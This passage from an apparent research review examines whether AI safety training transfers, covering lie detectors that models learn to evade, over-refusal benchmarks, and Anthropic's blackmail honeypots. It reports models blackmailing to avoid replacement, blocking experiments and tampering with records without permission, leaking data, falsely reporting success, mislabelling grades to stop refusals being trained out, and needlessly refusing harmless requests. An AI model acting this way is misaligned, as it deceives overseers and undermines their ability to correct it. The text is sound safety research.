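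The study also casts doubt on earlier reports of detectors failing or succeeding. Many earlier model organisms may not have been lying, so a detector that found no lie in them may have been right. In one Liars' Bench dataset about hazardous questions, an automated check disagreed with the marked correct answer for 34% of the samples labelled as lies, although the checking model can also make mistakes. A well-known probe had reportedly caught 96% of lies on a role-play test at a 1% false alarm rate, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in how the released code set the threshold. With the error corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

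### A near-perfect transfer from TruthfulQA to MMLU

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports one of the strongest positive results. For each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, Zolfaghari fine-tuned an "honest" copy on correct answers and a "dishonest" copy on plausible wrong ones, then trained a probe to distinguish the two copies by their internal activity on TruthfulQA questions. On questions from seven MMLU subjects, the probe's AUROC was at least 0.993 for four of the models and 0.91 for the smallest. If the probe were a general lie detector, the transfer ratio would be close to 1.

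The questions changed from common misconceptions to school and college subjects, but the two fine-tuned copies, the pairing of a correct answer with a wrong one, and the method for reading the activity stayed the same. All the honest examples came from one copy and all the dishonest examples from the other, so a probe could get a perfect score on any set of questions just by distinguishing the two copies.

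Zolfaghari tested whether a probe could tell copies apart for reasons unrelated to honesty by fine-tuning two more copies on random data. A probe separated these copies with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. The direction it used had little overlap with the one that separated the honest and dishonest copies, which Zolfaghari takes as some evidence that the two signals are largely distinct. But each pair of copies may differ in its own way, so the small overlap doesn't show that the original probe had learned anything about honesty.

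The AUROC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59 on reworded TruthfulQA questions, which is odd, since a reworded question is presumably closer to the original than an MMLU question is. The copies used for this check may have been trained with different settings, so the rewording may not be the only cause of the drop. Zolfaghari also does not claim that the dishonest copies knew the right answers, so even a sound result would have been about trained errors, which are not necessarily lies.

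The same confusion can affect detectors that read only text. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity* (Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues) tested a sandbagging detector that caught 89% of cases when the examples came from a mixture of models. It caught only 2% when the honest and deceptive examples came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model wrote the text.

### When the detector helps to train the model

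Developers can also use a lie detector to decide which answers training should reward, but this risks teaching the model to tell lies the detector misses. Cundy and Gleave (2025) tested this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using 65,000 synthetic conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive reply. They simulated human raters who usually preferred the deceptive reply unless the detector had flagged it. They trained Llama models on these preferences with either GRPO, which learns from the model's own attempts, or DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of replies.

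| Training method | Lies the detector caught | Trained model's replies that were deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, deception rose abruptly once the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, and models trained with such detectors deceived in the great majority of their replies. With DPO, deception rose more gradually as the detector got worse, and stayed much lower.

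How often the model deceived also depended on how strongly training penalised it for drifting from its starting point, which was fairly honest. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, strengthening this penalty cut deception under GRPO from 95% to as little as 25% when the detector caught about 68% of lies. With a very weak penalty, the model evaded the detector by opening every reply with a note of caution and a vague reference to "initial reports".

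The detector used in training missed almost all of the trained models' lies. A developer who measured honesty with that same detector could have concluded that a model was almost entirely honest when it lied in 93% of its replies. Cundy and Gleave avoided this by having GPT-4o judge the replies, after checking that its judgments agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

Their training and test conversations came from the same dataset, however, so the detector was not tested on unfamiliar lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a follow-up by Adam-Day, Cundy and Gleave, applied the method to models with up to 405 billion parameters. Undetected deception fell from 34% in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. But the method was unreliable when the detector's training data differed from the model's fine-tuning data, and the detector could then wrongly flag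 many honest replies.

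## Does refusal training learn harm, or the look of harmful requests?

Many lie detectors learned surface features of their training examples, and a model can learn to refuse in much the same way. To teach refusal, developers usually list harmful requests, pair each with a refusal, and mix in ordinary requests with helpful answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

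$$L = \alpha \sum_i \ell(x_h^i, y_r^i) + (1-\alpha) \sum_j \ell(x_b^j, y_a^j)$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on one example, $x_h$ a harmful request, $y_r$ a refusal, $x_b$ a harmless request and $y_a$ a helpful answer. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the refusals count.

A shortcut can keep this loss low. For instance, if nearly every request about explosives is paired with a refusal in training, refusing the whole topic works as well as judging each request. Format can also become a cue, for example if every refusal occurs in a plain chat without tools.

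A model that relies on such cues may answer a harmful request in an unfamiliar form and refuse a harmless one in a familiar form. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models refused harmful requests far less often when the requests were rewritten in the past tense, and that refusals recovered once training included such examples. OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, had the same weakness, though their answers were often less useful to an attacker. In an example from Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, the later o3 refused one request for some technical details but fully answered a less malicious-sounding request for the same details.

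The retraining also raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate on borderline harmless requests from 3% to between 6% and 61%, depending on how much refusal data Andriushchenko and Flammarion included.

### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues studied what else a model learns from harmful requests by having GPT-4o remove only the harm from each one. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it and retrieving documents legally. They call what remains a refusal trigger, because it is harmless but appeared with a refusal in training.

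GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. Level 1 keeps every object and action but changes the words, level 2 may drop one element, and level 3 may drop any number. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without its original refusals refused these harmless requests after supervised fine-tuning.

| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only (α = 1) | Mostly weighted to helpful answers (α = 0.2) |
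|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6% | 100.0% | 71.4% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% | 100.0% | 70.6% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained only on refusals refused almost everything, so its results reveal little about what triggers refusal. The last column is more informative. New words barely changed the refusal rate, while dropping objects and actions lowered it considerably, so the model seems to have learned what the requests were about more than their exact wording. But it still refused 45% of requests that had little left in common with the training data, far above 2%.

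To fix this, Xue and colleagues replaced the harmless half of the training data, about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, with 248 harmless requests built from the triggers, each with a helpful answer.

| Test | Before training | With Alpaca | With trigger-matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
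| Harmless but alarming requests refused (OR-Bench-Hard) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

A school maths problem shares almost nothing with a harmful request, so the 95.8% looks more like a shift in the default answer than a response to triggers. The matched data nearly eliminated that shift, but it worked less well on requests that sound alarming, and the model answered harmful requests somewhat more often.

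The harmless examples had to be close to the harmful ones. When the researchers built them from level 2 or level 3 rewrites instead, the model refused 54.6% and 60.3% of the chat requests, respectively, about as many as with Alpaca.

The exact rates are uncertain because the grader only searched for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) compared a similar phrase search with two language-model judges. The search gave GPT-5 mini a higher refusal rate (32.8%) than the judges did (20.9%), because the model often opens with a refusal phrase and then answers. The search undercounted refusals by Claude Opus 5, which refuses more conversationally.

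### Tests of over-refusal

XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early test of whether models refuse safe requests that look harmful. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) describes it as having 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones in similar language. A safe prompt might ask how to "kill" a Python process, which means to stop it.

In the same year, Bianchi and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on their small safety dataset could reject harmless requests. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, used 256 examples from this dataset to find out why. Most of its responses consist of a stock refusal and a reason. Llama 3.1 8B trained on responses in this form answered 39% of XSTest's safe prompts. It answered 71% when the stock refusal was removed from the training responses, and 80% with reasons that named the requested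 action. On two sets of openly harmful requests, none of these versions answered more than 6%.

The wording of the stock phrase was only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason instead, the model answered 44% of the safe prompts. Any fixed opening apparently encourages the model to decide based on superficial cues.

They also added the stock refusal only to responses to requests containing a particular word, such as "shoot" or "steal". The model then answered fewer harmless requests containing that word. For "shoot", the share answered fell from 88% to 72%, while the models trained on other keywords stayed at 88% or above. The result for "money" is weaker, because the models trained on other keywords also answered fewer of those requests.

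Over-refusal can also look like successful transfer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests. The model's average rate of unsafe responses on broader tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, as if it had learned to recognize harm in general from one topic. But it also refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2% before the training.

OR-Bench, a later benchmark by Cui and colleagues, has 80,000 machine-generated prompts that seem harmful but aren't, and a smaller hard set. FalseReject is a newer set of harmless prompts, and HarmBench contains harmful ones. Jordan ran six models on these tests in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which the model itself wrote a refusal.

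| Model | XSTest, safe prompts | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |

XSTest no longer separates these models. They may have become better at judging harm, or developers may have trained them on similar prompts, since the test has been public for years. The newer sets still produce many refusals, and the models that refuse more harmless prompts also tend to refuse more harmful ones. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 models. Some of the difference between models may therefore come from how readily they refuse rather than how well they recognise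 harm.

Some refusals come from a separate filter. Anthropic's filter blocked another 17.4% of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts sent to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Filters can also depend on irrelevant features. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a choice between a gamble and a sure option. The calls ended in a refusal 89% of the time when the gamble came first, but only 1% of the time when the sure option came first. A developer who counts both kinds of refusal together can't tell whether to change the model's training or the filter.

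### Training on the safety of the answer

Yuan and colleagues, at OpenAI, tried to make safety depend less on how a request sounds. Their method, safe-completion training, scores the model's answer for safety $s$ and helpfulness $h$, each from 0 to 1, and uses the product as the reward:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A safe answer can get a high reward by fulfilling the request or, if that would be unsafe, by offering useful alternatives.

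The researchers trained two models that resembled o4-mini and differed only in their safety training. One learned when to refuse and the other learned safe completion. They tested both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. A language model sorted the prompts by apparent intent and graded the answers. It scored helpfulness from 1 to 4, but only for safe answers.

| Apparent intent | Safety with safe completion | Helpfulness of safe answers |
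|---|---|---|
| Benign | About the same | Slightly higher |
| Unclear (dual-use) | Higher | Slightly higher |
| Malicious | About the same | More than 1 point higher |

The gain in safety came on requests whose wording is the least reliable guide to their purpose, as one would expect if the model had begun to take its answer into account. But the prompts were not matched pairs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

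The large gain in helpfulness on malicious prompts calls for some caution because the grader gave a bare refusal 1 point and a reply with helpful alternatives 3, and training had directly rewarded such alternatives. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, also preferred the new style, so the gain did not come only from fitting the grader. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

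OpenAI also used the method for GPT-5. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers to prompts about biological risks, 14.7% were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the training method may not explain the whole improvement.

### Refusal across languages

Translation changes the wording of a request while leaving the harm mostly the same. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) started with Llama models whose refusals had been disabled and trained them to prefer refusals to harmful answers, using either 2,889 English examples or 2,889 in each of 12 European languages. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers to harmful test requests.

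| Model and test language | Before training | English only | All 12 languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, English | 74.7% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 8B, six lower-resource languages | 59.0% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 70B, English | 81.1% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 70B, six lower-resource languages | 68.7% | 9.1% | 0.8% |

Most of the effect of English training carried over to languages such as Polish and Latvian. The transfer ratio is about 0.75 for both models, close to the maximum possible (0.80 and 0.85), which is below 1 because the rate of harmful answers started lower in those languages. These ratios are averages, and some languages did much worse. After English training, the 70B model still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the Slovenian requests. The smaller model did better on this measure with English training than with training in all 12 languages, but it often replied in the wrong language.

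Refusal may have transferred unusually easily here because the original Llama models already refused in these languages. English training may have restored an old behaviour rather than spread a new one. The measure counts only harmful answers, so it can't show whether the models began to refuse harmless requests in Slovenian or Polish.

Results vary more in other studies. In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), training on high-resource languages alone left Gemma-2-9B with 1.2% harmful answers on a multilingual version of the AdvBench test, and Qwen3-8B with 5.9% on that test and 23.4% on another test, MultiJail. A systematic review, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), concludes that safety behaviour learned in high-resource languages often degrades in low-resource ones. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) offers correlational evidence for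 one possible reason, which is that prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to a model's English representation of harm.

### What would count as having learned harm

To separate harm from appearance, a test needs all four combinations:

| | Alarming wording | Plain wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Withhold the harmful content | Withhold the harmful content |
| **Harmless request** | Answer | Answer |

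A model's refusals vary by row if it has learned harm and by column if it has learned only wording. A pair should count as correct only if the model handles both requests correctly. A model that refuses everything then scores zero on pairs that are worded similarly but contain only one harmful request.

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, made such pairs by replacing the sensitive target of a request with a harmless one while keeping the topic, key terms and sentence structure. They used only the 213 sets on which all six of their models behaved as intended. This filtering suits their study of how refusal works inside a model, but a test of whether models have learned to recognize harm should include the pairs that models fail.

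Jordan took 265 requests for usable material that models had sometimes refused and rewrote them as requests for only an explanation of the same topic. The models never refused 263 of the rewritten requests, so they were not simply refusing topics. But the original requests came from sets labelled harmless or controversial, so the result doesn't show that the models were refusing the right requests.

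Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took harmless OR-Bench prompts that models refused and replaced one influential word with a synonym, changing the wording but not the harm. Refusal rates fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) varied harm and wording separately. Refusal depended mostly on harm, but one model also refused 59% of harmless requests with alarming wording.

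Someone still has to decide which requests are harmful. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help evading unjust or absurd rules, which may be justified even though they involve breaking a rule. A test that labels all rule-breaking as harmful would reward a model for using rule-breaking as another proxy for harm.

The pairs also need to be made in a different way from the training data. For example, Xue and colleagues' harmless version of the filing-cabinet request contains the words "legally and securely". If many of GPT-4o's edits add such words, a model trained on them could learn to treat the words as a sign that a request is harmless, and that shortcut would also work on a test made with the same edits.

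## What happened when a developer trained on scenarios like its own alignment test?

Anthropic's Claude models had failed one of its alignment tests. To correct this, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared training on scenarios that resembled the test with training on conversations that looked very different. Both kinds of data could reduce misbehaviour on the test from 22% to about 1%. But the scenarios brought no matching gain on a broader assessment, where the conversations did better with a small fraction of the data.

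### The test and its look-alikes

The test consists of three honeypot scenarios, fictional situations that offer a model a tempting way to misbehave. Anthropic's researchers built them by hand for models acting as agents, which read emails and use software tools with little supervision. In the best-known scenario, the model reads company emails revealing that an executive plans to wipe it and that he is having an affair. The model could threaten to expose the affair unless he cancels the plan. In the other two, the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes.

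Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account, reports that Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Claude Sonnet 4, the model in most of the experiments below, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across the three scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training. Nearly all the safety data Anthropic used to train the Claude 4 models consisted of ordinary chats without tools, and the training apparently didn't carry over to agents. Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a sabotage scenario when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude, even though the name has no bearing on whether sabotage is acceptable.

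To fix this, the researchers had Claude write tens of thousands of new scenarios with the same structure as the test. Each gives the model a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. In one, an AI that assesses damaged boats is about to compete with a rival system for all future repair work, and staff emails suggest sabotaging the rival. The researchers collected responses to these scenarios, used a language model to remove any that chose the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest.

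Misbehaviour on the hand-built test fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed an assistant turning down a very similar temptation. Selecting responses with the reward model from Anthropic's reinforcement learning was even less effective. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was no better than Claude at judging how an agent should behave in such a situation.

Better explanations helped much more. While generating responses, the researchers added an instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to humans. The AI in these responses still turned down the temptation, but put more effort into explaining its ethical reasons. The researchers deleted the instruction before training on the responses, which reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. Increasing the data from about 29 million to 85 million tokens (the word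 fragments that models process) reduced it to about 1%.

### A broader assessment

The look-alike scenarios and the test had different authors, so they were not built in quite the same way. But they shared a basic plot, in which an agent can advance its goal by doing something plainly wrong. To find out whether the improvement extended beyond scenarios with that plot, Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment.

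In this assessment, one AI model acts as the auditor. It receives a description of a possible problem, sets up a situation, writes the user's messages and invents the results of any tools the tested model uses. Another model then scores the transcript. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic used about 600 such descriptions and ran each one three times.

Training on the look-alikes did not reduce misbehaviour on this assessment. The transfer ratio, which is the gain on this assessment divided by the gain on the honeypot test, is therefore close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can remove the visible sign of a problem while leaving most of the problem in place. The test then becomes less useful for finding the problem.

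They think it is sensible to train directly on the inputs that cause trouble when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one particular jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety training). In that case, the model needs to resist little beyond that trick. Blackmail worried them because they saw it as one example of a much wider failure.

The flat result is somewhat ambiguous because the overall misbehaviour score includes both helping people with harmful projects and harmful acts the model takes on its own initiative. A model could have become less willing to cheat for its own ends in many settings and still show little change in this average. A breakdown by type of misbehaviour would be a fairer test of whether the honeypot training carried over to nearby situations.

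### Advice on someone else's dilemma

The alternative was the "difficult advice" dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. The user has a reasonable goal but could reach it by breaking rules or avoiding oversight. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on more of the network without human approval, because attackers are exploiting the approval delay. The assistant declines to choose a threshold, explains why that decision belongs to the people responsible for the grid, and suggests ways to speed up approval.

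These conversations are several rungs away from the honeypots. The model has no job to protect and takes no actions. The researchers made them in six steps:

1. Split Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants Claude to behave, into sections.
2. Generate situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem.
3. Have Claude draft the prompt.
4. Have Claude review and improve the prompt.
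5. Generate a response with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Give Claude the whole conversation and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit that section better.

With only 3 million tokens of this data, Sonnet 4 did as well on the honeypots as it had with 85 million tokens of look-alikes. It also had the best overall misbehaviour score on the broader assessment. In the blackmail scenario, the retrained model considered using the affair, rejected this as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and decided to accept its replacement.

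The 28-fold difference in data may overstate the difference in efficiency. The look-alike transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens, and such scenarios contain long emails and tool instructions that teach the model little about how to respond. Even so, the advice data changed behaviour on the test without resembling it.

### Distance or better answers?

It is tempting to conclude that training works better when it is further from the test. But the quality of the responses differed too. Kutasov and colleagues repeated the advice training with individual steps left out. Without step 4, misbehaviour on the honeypots was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full version. Without step 6, it was 19%. The two kinds of scenario can be compared with and without the improved responses:

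| Training scenarios | Weaker responses | Better responses |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike honeypots | 15% | 3%, or 1% with more data |
| Difficult advice | 19% | 1% |

Sonnet 4 started at 22%, so advice conversations with weaker responses barely helped. On this test, the quality of the responses mattered much more than the type of scenario. The difference between the training scenarios and the test can't have produced the low score, although it may still explain the better result on the broader assessment.

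The experiments don't settle that either. The better look-alike responses came from a short instruction about transparency and respect for human decisions. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each response using part of the constitution as a reference. A fairer comparison would apply the same rewrite to the look-alike responses and then test both models on the broader assessment. If the advice model still did better, distance would be a much more convincing explanation.

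Kutasov and colleagues also used the honeypot score to choose their data. They compared many versions of a dataset on the honeypots, and they describe trying many versions as one of the most important parts of their work. This makes the winning score look a little too good. If ten datasets were equally effective and their measured scores varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would typically look about 3 points better than the average. Such luck can't explain a fall from 22% to 1%, but it could explain the difference between 3% and 1%.

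The advice data also targeted the same fault as the test, the model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its interests. The researchers began by giving Claude a summary of this fault and asking for relevant principles from the constitution. So the training changed the setting and the model's role but still addressed a known weakness. Its success on the honeypots is evidence of transfer to a new form of that weakness, but weaker evidence of transfer to faults the researchers had not thought of.

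Finally, Anthropic produced both the training data and the broader assessment, which it normally uses Claude models to run and score. A Claude grader might favour the explicit ethical reasoning that Claude had written into the training responses. This is less of a problem for the honeypots because they test whether the model takes a particular harmful action. An outside assessment with other graders would better test whether the advice data improved behaviour more widely.

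### Adding tools that the model doesn't need

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a much simpler change to the reinforcement learning that followed. Their existing safety exercises covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request in a plain chat, with a short system prompt or none. The researchers kept the user's requests, added descriptions of tools, and wrote longer and more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described circumstances that supposedly made it acceptable to help.

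The tools were never useful for the task, and a human was always part of the conversation. Mixing these exercises with the plain chats still made honeypot scores improve faster during training. The effect was small but significant according to the main results, which is a safer reading than the substantial reduction in misbehaviour reported in the introduction.

This fits the idea that the plain chat format had become a cue, since even unused tools make the exercises look more like the honeypots. But the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time, so the tools may not explain all of the improvement. One run with only the tools and another with only the new prompts would show which mattered.

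### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on the look-alike honeypots. It trained Opus 4.5 on requests for advice instead. Kutasov and colleagues cite the difference between these models as further evidence. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but they found that in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

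The direct training appeared to work extremely well on the honeypots. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports two deceptive actions in about 52,000 prompts. Sonnet 4.5 also improved on broader tests. Its overall misbehaviour score in the automated assessment was more than 50% better than that of Sonnet 4, which had the best score of any earlier Claude model. This result differs from the experiments in which honeypot training brought no wider gain, probably because those experiments added one dataset to an existing model, whereas Sonnet 4.5 also differed from Sonnet 4 in many other ways.

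The same problem affects the comparison with Opus 4.5, which is a later model and came after Anthropic had also introduced training on documents about the constitution. Its misbehaviour score was significantly better than the previous best, but Haiku 4.5 had set that record after training on the honeypots. Anthropic also compared models from several developers, using a version of the assessment with graders from three companies. Opus 4.5 led on the safety measures, and only Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 came close. Honeypot training evidently doesn't prevent a model from behaving well elsewhere, though other parts of the training may have been responsible for the good behaviour.

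Two outside organisations tested an early version of Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic published their findings. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model acted to preserve itself about half as often as Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception in its own tasks, while comparison models reached rates of up to 12%. The institute's tests were not fully independent of Anthropic, because they built on its auditing tool and original honeypot study. Both organisations found that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier Claude models did. Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the low rate of deception.

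The original honeypot study, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, found that a model misbehaved less when it said it was in a test. To see how much this mattered for Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed internal activity related to recognising tests and ran the scenarios again. The table shows how often the model mentioned a test, and how often it misbehaved before and after this change.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misbehaved | Misbehaved with recognition suppressed |
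|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alikes similar to the training data | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | At most a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The range in the first row covers different ways of suppressing recognition, most of which gave misbehaviour rates of 5% or less. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the same look-alikes. In the worst case, most of Sonnet 4.5's advantage disappeared on the scenarios closest to its training. On research sabotage, where Sonnet 4 misbehaved over 40% of the time, nearly all of the advantage remained. Suppressing random features instead caused no misbehaviour on the look-alikes, so the increase was not just due to disrupting the model.

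In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi argues that test recognition is not the main reason for the better scores. The model's behaviour also improved in parts of the assessment that used situations it could just as easily meet in ordinary use. The sabotage results support this view. Recognition still had some effect on the blackmail test, since suppressing it in a later experiment raised Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate from 0% to about 7%.

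Similar interventions on Opus 4.5 had little effect, increasing blackmail only slightly, although the methods were not identical. Opus 4.5 mentioned being tested about as often as Sonnet 4.5, so leaving out the honeypots did not make it less suspicious by the end of training. Anthropic stopped using the honeypots as its main evidence about this kind of misbehaviour, and it didn't publish the full results for Haiku 4.5. Anthropic explains in that model's system card, in a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that the suite contained many similar versions of three core scenarios and that it did not trust the results to represent real extreme situations.

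### New failures in newly built scenarios

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, and Anthropic has used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every released model since Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) describes a search for agentic failures beyond that test. The researchers wrote new scenarios, had an AI auditor play them out with models from several developers, and read the transcripts.

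In one scenario, set in an AI company's research team, the model has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to report on itself, but the project leader has decided to go ahead. In a second, the founder of a failing company wants help hiding from investors a $35,000 payment to himself. In a third, the model works for a fictional version of Anthropic and discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. The table shows how many runs out of 20 each Claude model failed.

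| Model | Changed or blocked the experiment without permission | Tampered with financial records | Sent confidential information outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

The Claude models always told the team when they had interfered with the experiment. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 runs and concealed it in 11. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data with zeros and then reported that the run had succeeded.

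The last column counts only leaks by the model itself, not cases where it helps a person leak. In an earlier run of the third scenario, the company's leaders told Opus 4.5 to drop the matter. It tried to email outside auditors, and when the system blocked the message, it turned to a worried junior employee. It gave her the evidence, told her how she could leak it, and helped her write a public question that would not look like whistleblowing. It also warned her of the risks and said it would not ask her to sacrifice her career.

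The fourth failure involved models grading other models. Lynch and colleagues used 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked grader models whether Sonnet had followed the instruction. The correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Opus 4.8 read that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, it gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When the "compliant" label had that consequence instead, Opus gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. Giving Opus the option to decline reduced the errors, but it still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of cases under the original wording.

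This matters for the broader assessment too, because Claude models commonly grade Claude models there, and a grader from the same family may share the values that led the tested model to misbehave. The effect was strongest when the prompt stated a consequence for training, which an ordinary grading prompt doesn't have to do. But Lynch and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked the AI auditor itself to label a transcript at the end of a run.

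In most of these cases, the Claude models acted on a moral objection or helped a user do something wrong, whereas in the blackmail scenario they were trying to save themselves. The advice data started from a summary about a model that takes extreme action to advance its own interests, so it may have been less relevant to these cases. The right conduct is also less obvious here. Under Claude's constitution, the model should object to serious wrongdoing but prefer cautious steps, such as declining to continue, over drastic action of its own.

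The rates don't measure how much the training helped, because Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that produced failures and adjusted some of them to particular models, including Opus 4.5. They also had no versions of the same models without the new training. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate, since a model with no failures in 20 could still have a true failure rate of 16%. The results do show that a model can score perfectly on the old honeypots and still fail at a substantial rate in new ones.

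In four later incidents identified by Anthropic, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Breaking into systems during a hacking exercise is very different from blackmailing an executive, and the honeypots were not designed to predict it.

### Anti-scheming training

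In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) from Apollo Research and OpenAI had more success with training aimed directly at a fault. They wanted to reduce covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason from written principles before it acts, in this case principles that prohibited covert action and deception.

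They tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training data and contained more than 180 environments. This gives much better evidence of transfer than three honeypots do, because a shortcut that works in one kind of scenario is unlikely to work in all of them.

| Model | Covert actions before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |

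The training also largely stopped a model from pursuing a hidden goal the researchers gave it beforehand. It did not eliminate covert actions, and the researchers still found misbehaviour when they searched more aggressively.

This differs from Anthropic's finding that training on look-alike honeypots did not carry over, perhaps because the two teams measured different things. Schoen and colleagues looked for one fault, covert action, in many settings, while Anthropic's overall score combined many faults, including some that the honeypots did not address. The anti-scheming training also gave the model explicit principles to reason from, and in Anthropic's experiments too, responses with better reasoning had much more effect than simple examples of good behaviour.

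After the training, the models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they might be in a test. Schoen and colleagues found that making a model more aware of being tested reduced its covert actions, while making it less aware increased them. They could not rule out that this greater awareness explained part of the improvement, so the rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher than 0.4%.

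## Do documents about well-behaved AI change conduct beyond the questions they were built from?

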